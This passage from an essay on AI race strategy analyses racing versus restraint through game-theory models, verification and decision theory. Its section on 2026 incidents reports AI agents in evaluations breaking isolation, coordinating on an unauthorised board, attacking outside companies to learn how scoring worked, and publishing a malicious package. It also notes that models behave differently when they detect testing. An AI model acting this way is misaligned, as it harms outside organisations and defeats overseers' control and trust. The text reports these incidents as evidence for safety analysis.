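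Their answer relies on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable one it can handle safely. The developer can continue as long as the second is ahead. It can use tests to see when the gap is closing, but they help only if it is then able to stop, an ability Carlsmith calls capability restraint. Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes deceives its supervisors, and expects to need six months to fix this. If its government regards even a three-month delay as a national defeat and won't let it stop for long enough, the test doesn't protect anyone from the danger it revealed.

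The advocate is right that safety research needs advanced systems, but it also needs time to use them, and racing shortens that time. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a more capable one replaces it. They could compensate by assigning twice as many people or AI systems to safety, but competition pushes that labour towards building the next model.

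Solving the technical problem of controlling AI systems removes only the risk of takeover by a misaligned system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad: misuse of an obedient system, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines through choices that each seemed sensible. If each of the five risks had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. The true figures are unknown and some of the risks may make others less likely, but several could occur long after a state had "won" the race.

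### The break-ins of 2026

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence about how well leading companies control their current systems. OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, a test of how well AI systems can hack. METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, investigated the incident and published its findings in August.

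About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, the score that developers use to train them.

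On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. According to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public Python software library, and it ran on 15 systems.

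In these incidents, isolation failed at two of the world's leading AI companies, and hundreds of agents cooperated on something their developers had not authorised. This is evidence against the racing advocate's premise that "we can keep it under control", because the agents were far weaker than a superintelligence. But neither incident was a takeover. The systems were in tests designed to make them hack, the companies found out, and according to METR's account the agents were pursuing a test score rather than lasting power. The incidents also do not show that competition caused the failures, since a developer in no hurry can set up a test badly too.

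Good behaviour in tests is not very reassuring either. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government could therefore receive good test results for a system that would act differently in use.

Even smaller accidents reduce what a state gains from AI. According to RAND (2026), damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains $300 billion a year from AI and loses $200 billion to such incidents would do worse than a slower one that gains $200 billion and loses $50 billion.

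### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a short version of their case, that winning the race could end American democracy. Advocates of racing usually say that the United States must win to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule. But whoever controlled a system stronger than foreign armies, perhaps a few officials or the head of one company, would also be stronger than Congress, the courts, the police and the American military. A crash programme would also be secret, so voters might learn about this new power only when it was too late to limit it.

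Democratic governments already control forces that could crush their citizens, and most have kept them under civilian control for a long time. But a would-be dictator needs most of an army to obey, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or officers can refuse to arrest a judge. A superintelligence that followed its operators' every instruction would remove this protection. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman therefore say that it would need to put moral or constitutional principles above those instructions. Designing such a system takes legal and political work as well as engineering, and a race leaves little time for this work.

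A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that power might become concentrated at home even if the country did not race, because its companies would still build powerful AI later. Some citizens might also prefer a domestic dictatorship to a foreign one. And the argument against racing has less force for a government that is already authoritarian, although its leaders should still worry about who operates the system. The risk that power becomes concentrated at home is therefore a good reason to build AI openly and under several independent authorities, but by itself a weaker reason not to build it at all.

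### The plain risk of losing

A state can also bear all the burdens of a race and still lose it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues list this as the first of three dangers, before war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The least careful competitor may have an advantage, because AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

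The chance of losing depends partly on whether the rival tries to win. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they doubt that China has been racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could persuade it to start. Suppose the United States would lose 30% of all-out races with China, and that China has a 20% chance of entering one unprovoked. If an American race raises that to 90%, the chance of losing an all-out race goes from 6% to 27%. Racing to prevent a Chinese victory would then make one more likely. These figures assume that the United States could respond in time if China started first, which an advocate of racing would dispute.

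### A lead as time for safety

In response to the argument about control, Aschenbrenner treats safety as a reason to move fast early on. He wrote that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to do extra safety work at the critical moment. A country only a week ahead would have too little lead to do this.

Racing to gain time for safety research only works if the lead is long enough. Suppose the United States would normally reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and China in 39. By racing, the United States gets there in 24. If China's pace does not change, the American lead grows from 3 months to 15, and researchers can spend those months studying the most advanced systems. But if the American effort alarms China, or China copies its results, China might get there in 28 months. The lead is then only 4 months, and the world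 has 12 months less to prepare than without the race. Gaining a lead by slowing the rival, for example by protecting model weights from theft, avoids most of this loss of preparation time.

Nobody knows how much time safety work would need. Estimates of China's present lag range from two or three months to about six. That would be enough time to repair a faulty safety test, but probably not to invent a new way to control systems more capable than their developers.

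The leading state must also be willing to give up some of its lead, and its reasons for racing make it less willing. A government that believes second place means subjugation will want to keep every month of its lead, especially since it can't be sure how close its rival is. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in this position would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

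Another gap in Aschenbrenner's plan, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is its assumption that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They suggest that sharing American expertise would be less demanding. A country that finds a good way to control a superintelligence has reason to share it, because no state gains if its rival loses control of one. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

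Aschenbrenner's reply would therefore be strongest for a state that had a lead of at least a year, had gained it without greatly speeding up its rival, and had laws or agreements that forced it to slow down when tests showed danger. No state is known to meet all three conditions.

### When holding back is no safer

Racing is dangerous, but a state might not be safer if it stopped while its rival carried on, as Katzke and Futerman admit. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead because that carries the lower risk.

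The example leaves out the other two barriers. If building the system also carries a 15% risk of a ruinous war, the total risk of racing rises to 23.5%, and holding back is slightly safer. If American restraint makes China less likely to build superintelligence, and the risk of holding back falls from 20% to 8%, holding back is safer even without the risk of war. A small change in the estimates can reverse the answer, and no government has estimates this precise.

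The answer also depends on how a state compares foreign domination with extinction. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic bomb test would burn up the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Suppose the American government considers Chinese dominance half as bad as loss of control, and thinks China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of its system. The 20% risk from holding back is then equivalent to an 11% risk of losing control, almost the same as the 10% risk from going ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which favours restraint.

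They decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain its opponent will race regardless. They regard such certainty as unrealistic, since no country is bound to race and each can influence the other through deterrence or agreements. Katzke and Futerman likewise conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Both arguments are good reasons to try to change the rival's behaviour, but they leave open what a state should do if that fails.

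A state in that position can still reduce its losses. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. These precautions would make coming second less dangerous, but they could not protect the country from a superintelligence that its rival had built and lost control of.

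## When restraint is the best reply to a rival

A state deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess too. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, starts with each side's options and the payoff each side gets from every combination of them. It then looks for Nash equilibria, combinations in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium is stable, though it may be bad for everyone.

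### Two games that differ in one ranking

Advocates of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would rather that neither raced than that both did, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In this table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the first number in each cell is A's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
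| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races, B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

In a trust dilemma one ranking is different: each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone.

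| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still races if it expects B to race, since racing then gives it 2 and holding back gives it 1. But if it expects B to hold back, it now holds back too. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and the states can reach mutual restraint, the better outcome, if each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

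How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, who see the race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50%.

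*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out how dangerous AI must be before one game becomes the other. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A state that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint once the chance of catastrophe exceeds this fraction:

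gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, its probability must be above 50% for restraint to be the best reply. That threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in the fraction, because the state loses in neither of the two outcomes it compares. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore can't by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back itself. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the state should hold back only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least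 77% sure.

### How competition wears away safety

Developers can also choose something between racing and stopping, such as testing a little less or releasing a model a little earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the other teams falls as hostility between the teams rises, reaching 0 between bitter enemies.

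Suppose two teams start out fully safe. The slower one can take the lead by dropping a few safety tests, and the faster one then drops a few to get it back. This continues until the slower team would lose more from the added danger than it would gain from a better chance of winning. If each team knows the other's capability, bitter enemies whose capabilities differ by 0.3 end up with a safety level of 0.3 for the leader, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The leader can stay fully safe only if it is ahead by 1 or more.

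Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that better information can make disaster more likely. They modeled two bitter enemies whose capabilities can each fall anywhere between 0 and 2. In their model, the chance of disaster is 0% if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. A team that knows both takes big risks whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak. With five fully informed teams, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Halving the hostility between two fully informed teams lowers it from 42% to 23%. When hostility is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, full information can be safer than private information.

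This is a problem for arms control, since inspections might reveal to each side how close the other is. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the result depends on how much luck there is in the race. The faster team always wins in the original model, but only usually wins in this one. A race is "decisive" if a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Letting states know each other's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping those capabilities private only when decisiveness is high. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety against a close rival, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

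Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners thought they were far behind, could not check, and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik also set off a rush, but it was public and showed that the two sides were close in space technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases show that these effects can happen but not how often.

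They also consider a race where the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. States then do less for safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone. This matters for AI if the developer in second place continues after the first has succeeded.

Neither model can represent a government that fears extinction more than defeat, because a disaster and a bitter enemy's victory are both worth 0 in each model.

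### When a head start is worth the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, separate the prize from the danger. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI, and exactly one of them gets there first. The first country receives A and the second B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c for the risk of catastrophe. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, less than one half, of beating an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

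(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose being first is worth 100 (A), being second is worth 20 (B), and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points (x), from 50% to 75%. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 25% of the difference between 100 and 20, which is 20. If the shared harm is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 30, they face a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the best reply only if the other country also shows restraint.

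In this model a country never gains by holding back alone, however great the harm from accelerating. Once its rival accelerates, both countries suffer the full harm anyway, and restraint only lowers a country's chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. Formal models of unilateral restraint disagree mainly about whether it does.

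They also examine a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. The countries can then agree to stay on the baseline path until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Suppose the advantage from accelerating alone is worth 30, the shared loss is 20, and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that breaks the agreement and is caught after one round has had only a 10% chance to use its advantage, for an expected gain of 3. It has also committed both sides to a race in which each loses 20. The threat of a response can therefore keep both on the baseline path.

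This calculation leaves out what countries earn before AGI arrives. If faster development brings in much more revenue before then, cheating becomes more attractive. Cooperation is also harder when AGI seems near, since a country that cheats is then more likely to win before the other side can respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, extends a similar model and finds that risks which build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

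### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a state should pause even if its rival races. Their paper, a preprint from May 2026 that has not been through peer review, uses four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. Zero means parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
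- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe is on a scale where a safe win counts as 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh an advantage in capability or speed.

When W is 1, a safe defeat counts as 0, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

Each state either pauses or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both sides, while a state that pauses and wins has no such chance. The safety level, s, is therefore 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing. Writing t for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is:

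chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [t × (1 − W) − (1 − t) × C]

The first bracket averages over a safe win and a catastrophe that the state causes. The second averages over a safe defeat and a catastrophe that the rival causes.

If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. This is 50% at parity. Racing while the rival pauses is equivalent to adding 0.15 to a state's lead, which raises its chance of winning at parity from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1.

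Each state has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. Writing L for the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B for 0.15 ÷ σ, the thresholds are:

Cooperation: C = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Unilateral: C = (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

At parity both states have the same thresholds. If W is 1 and σ is 0.1, then L is 0.5 and B is 1.5, and the formulas give about 1.6 for cooperation and 8.9 for unilateral restraint. Below 1.6 a state races whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it does whatever it expects its rival to do. Above 8.9 it pauses regardless. The payoffs for four values of C show how the game changes:

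| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always better |

Even when a state should pause whatever its rival does, pausing alone gains it very little. When C is 10, pausing alone raises its payoff only from −1.08 to −1.04, because the rival's racing causes most of the remaining danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%, while the state's chance of a safe victory drops from 42.5% to 18%. If the rival pauses too, the payoff rises to 0.50. A government that expected a catastrophe this bad should therefore put most of its effort into getting its rival to pause too.

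A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds at parity to about 0.8 and 5.9. Any reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive is therefore also a reason for restraint. A larger role for luck has a similar effect, because racing then achieves less. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

### Leaders, laggards and four worlds

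A state that is ahead has less to gain from racing, and the two states' thresholds move apart. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table gives the range of C for each world, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | C at parity | C at a gap of 0.2 |
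|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion is the most troubling world for a careful leader. At a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the leader does better by pausing, whether the laggard races or pauses. But if the leader pauses, the laggard does better by racing, because its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% and that gain outweighs the added danger. The leader cannot fix this by earning the laggard's trust, since the laggard already expects the leader to pause. It would have to make losing less bad for the laggard, for instance by offering a share of the benefits. If W fell to 0.6, the laggard would pause too. This is consistent with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky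 technology races, in which a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

Under these formulas, the trust dilemma disappears once the leader would win more than about 79% of races between equally careful states. The leader then holds back even if its rival doesn't, or the laggard races even if the leader holds back, or both. For some values of C, a clear lead makes mutual restraint more secure. When C is 5 and the gap is 0.2, for example, both states pause without needing to trust each other, whereas at parity they might still race. Anything that closes the gap, including chip purchases by the laggard, could make trust necessary again.

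### How far the assumptions can bend

Unilateral restraint is worthwhile in this model only because a state that pauses can still win. Even when both states pause, one of them always builds a safe superintelligence in the end, so the "moratorium" is slow and perfectly safe development. If a pause instead means not building at all, and both states value a world without superintelligence halfway between victory and defeat, the cooperation threshold at parity rises from 1.6 to about 2.3. The unilateral threshold disappears, because pausing against a racing rival gives the rival certain victory and leaves the risk at 15%. The LessWrong post also concludes that, unless catastrophe is certain, holding back alone is never worthwhile if only the winner's system matters. In a comment below the post, its author accepts that the answer changes if a losing state's AI could also escape control. A state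 that paused would then remove one of two sources of danger.

The case for unilateral restraint depends on whether a slower, safer project still has a real chance of finishing first, and whether a government's own project adds danger that its rival's race doesn't already create. A government can try to find out both. The case for mutual restraint depends on neither, provided that a catastrophe would be bad enough.

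The 15% risk is only loosely grounded. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and on an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures cover the overall risk from AI, not how much of it a state adds by racing or how much would remain if the state paused.

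Changing the 15% in the formulas gives odd results, because the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. At 5%, the thresholds at parity become 2.9 and 5.2, so a lower risk makes unilateral restraint easier to justify, but only because racing has also become less useful. If the gain in speed is held at its original level, the thresholds are about 6.8 and 32 with a 5% risk, and about 0.3 and 3.1 with a 30% risk. A state that thinks racing adds little danger therefore needs to regard catastrophe as far worse than defeat before it has a selfish reason to hold back.

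In the model's formulas, one of the states always succeeds in building superintelligence, and σ only sets how much luck affects which one, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of being impossible, and the states' choices made no difference in that case, every gap between payoffs would halve and the thresholds would stay the same. A sceptical government might still refuse to race, but its reason would be the expense.

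Real states can also choose more than once. A state that pauses and then sees its rival racing can start again, so a short pause sets it back less than the model implies. It can also pause later, when it knows more about the danger. But the hope of pausing later can become a reason to race first, as it does in Aschenbrenner's plan.

Restraint becomes more fragile as more countries are involved. If each rival is 90% likely to pause and they decide independently, a state facing one rival can be 90% sure that no rival will race, but a state facing four can be only 66% sure. Assuming two players is a fair simplification as long as only the United States and China have enough chips and researchers, but it becomes less fair as training gets cheaper.

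Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party may care more about the next election than about a national interest years away. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that an individual leader might hope superintelligence will save him from ageing and death, and so value winning far more than his country does. Finally, in the model, both states know C, but real governments act on their own estimates, which may be mistaken.

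### What verification would have to achieve

In a trust dilemma, a state that is already racing should stop only if it is confident enough that its rival will stop too. Verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, can provide this confidence. The confidence needed falls quickly as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the state has more to gain from a mutual pause and less to fear from being the only one to stop.

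The table shows how good the checks would need to be at parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. It assumes that a state initially thinks its rival is only 10% likely to keep a pause, as it might after years of racing, and that inspectors never accuse an innocent country.

| C | Confidence needed to pause | Share of secret racing that inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 3% |
| 3 | 48% | 12% |
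| 5 | 20% | 44% |

How strict an agreement has to be depends on how bad the parties think a catastrophe would be. At a C of 5, an inspectorate that missed four in ten secret projects would still be good enough, which supports Katzke and Futerman's view that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. At a C of 2, missing even one in twenty would be unacceptable.

Inspections also have to catch cheating in time. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, with an advantage worth 30, a shared loss of 20 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least 11 rounds. If a round lasts three months, inspectors have more than two and a half years to find it. If the chance of AGI rises to 50% a round, cheating is worthwhile after only two rounds, so inspectors have to find it within about three months. An agreement made early would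 need faster inspections as AI got closer to AGI.

Inspectors need to find out what a rival is doing, not how capable it is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information applies to capability. A state can show that it has no large training run under way without revealing how good its algorithms are. The less it reveals about them, the less tempted a close rival is to skimp on safety.

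Arms control also often fails because inspections would reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states often reject inspections because the information that proves compliance would also help an enemy plan an attack. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI in general, so a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. Superintelligence projects may be easier to separate from other AI, as long as they need enormous data centres that satellites can see. States could also keep their largest training sites apart from the computers that run military AI, so that an inspector at one learns nothing about the other. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could catch some of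 what satellites miss.

This optimism depends on how developers train AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if training no longer needed large sites. Satellite images also can't show whether a large data centre is training a forbidden model or answering questions for customers. Inspectors would need access to the site or to records from the chips to find out, and governments are more likely to refuse such access.

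Leaving a mutual race is harder than staying out of one, since neither side wants to stop first. Each has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it. A state can help by promising to pause if its rival does, and by making the first steps small and easy to check, such as letting inspectors count the chips at one site. When C is 5 and the two states are at parity, a state that stops while its rival keeps racing loses about 0.11 compared with racing on, but it gains about 0.83 if both stop. A cautious government could accept that risk for a trial period.

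In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival has paused does not help by itself, because racing has its highest payoff when the rival has paused. The parties also need to respond to violations. Suppose C is 1 and the other state resumes racing and regains parity if inspectors catch a cheat in time. Both states then get the mutual-race payoff of 0.28, whereas a successful cheat would get 0.57. Mutual restraint yields 0.50, so a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If both governments thought a catastrophe no worse than defeat, the chance of being caught would have to be about 72%.

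## How to judge a strategy that rests on doubtful beliefs

Real governments, unlike the states in these models, have only beliefs about what the winner gains and how bad a catastrophe would be, and some of those beliefs are false. Suppose a government stays out of the race because it thinks AI is overrated, and AI then proves powerful and dangerous. The government did something sensible for a mistaken reason, and whether its strategy was good depends on the standard used to judge it.

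### Belief, evidence and fact

*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's three senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent knew all the relevant facts. The same standards work for strategy if "wrong" is taken to mean "bad for the state's survival, security and prosperity".

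In one of Parfit's examples, a walker disturbs a poisonous snake. She believes that running away will save her life, but this kind of snake attacks moving targets, so she will live only if she stands still. She should run if we judge by her beliefs, but stand still if we judge by the facts. If we judge by the evidence, the answer depends on what she could have known. If a sign at the start of the path explained how the snakes behave, she should stand still, even if she walked past without reading it.

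The belief-relative standard is the right one for prediction. Anyone watching the walker should expect her to run, and a rival trying to predict what a state will do needs to know what its leaders believe, however foolish the belief. The evidence-relative standard is better for advice and criticism. A government can't act on facts that nobody has, but it can consult specialists and give up beliefs that the evidence contradicts. The fact-relative standard is useful for assessing how things turned out, but it is a poor basis for praise or blame because it rewards luck. Accepting a 10% risk of extinction for a small gain is a terrible gamble, even though a state that does so will get away with it nine times in ten.

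Parfit later added a fourth sense, relative to the agent's moral beliefs. It matters less for judging strategy once one has settled what counts as the state's interest.

### A choice that everyone knows is not the best

The evidence can favour an option that is certainly not the best one in fact. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a case from Parfit, who credits it to the philosopher Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, flood water is coming, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

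| Action | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft leads to five deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to one. The rescuers should therefore leave both shafts open, even though they know that blocking the right one would save everybody. Telling them to do whatever is actually best would not help, since they can't find out what that is in time.

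Nor should they do whatever is most likely to be best in fact. Leaving both shafts open is the right choice here, even though it has no chance of being the best one. Kolodny and MacFarlane give another example, of a driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best choice in light of all the facts, but the driver still shouldn't do it. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding might be fine. The driver needs to know how bad a collision would be as well as how likely it is. Similarly, a government that thinks AI is probably controllable has not yet shown that it should race.

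The miners case also shows why a state shouldn't rely on the following argument about AI. Either superintelligence is controllable or it isn't. If it is, the state should race, and if it isn't, the state should stop. So the state should either race or stop. The parallel argument about the miners reaches the false conclusion that the rescuers should block one of the shafts. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A", for sentences of this kind. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up the rule, and Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, shows that the debate continues. A government can reject the argument before the debate is settled, because all these philosophers want to avoid the false conclusion.

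A cautious middle course on AI can resemble leaving both shafts open. The figures in this table are invented. Each shows how much worse a strategy turns out than the best choice in that situation.

| Strategy | Cost if AI is controllable | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 100 |
| Build slowly, ready to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 40 | 0 |

Building slowly is never the best choice for a state that knows whether AI is controllable. But if the state sees a 30% chance that AI is uncontrollable, the expected loss is 30 for racing, 28 for stopping and 10 for building slowly. Building slowly has the lowest expected loss whenever that chance is between 10% and 75%.

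Some compromises are much worse than this, such as building fast enough to create danger but too slowly to win anything. If the middle course led to a loss of more than 29 in both situations, either racing or stopping would be better, whatever the odds. Roussel and colleagues model only racing and pausing. They expect that adding a third option, continued development with more attention to safety, would produce a "Goldilocks-zone", but only under very specific circumstances. So a government defending a middle course has to show that the loss from it would be low whichever way AI turns out.

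Kolodny and MacFarlane also consider what an adviser should say. If an adviser knows that the miners are in shaft A, she should tell the rescuers to block it, even though their own evidence supports leaving both shafts open. In another version, she doesn't know where the miners are, but she understands the flow of water better than the rescuers do. She knows that leaving both open will make a clay wall collapse, so that all the miners die or none do, while blocking A will limit the deaths to one. Her advice to block A fits what she knows, but not the rescuers' evidence or the full facts.

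An outside critic may know more about machine learning than the government does but less about secret intelligence, so the two may judge the same strategy on different evidence. A fair standard is the evidence the government had, plus any it could have obtained with reasonable effort, because otherwise a government could escape blame by avoiding information.

### Misperception and credible theories

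Even intelligent governments can misread their evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how this happens in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). As The Cove's *Book Review* summarises it, people fit new information into their existing beliefs and perceive what they expect.

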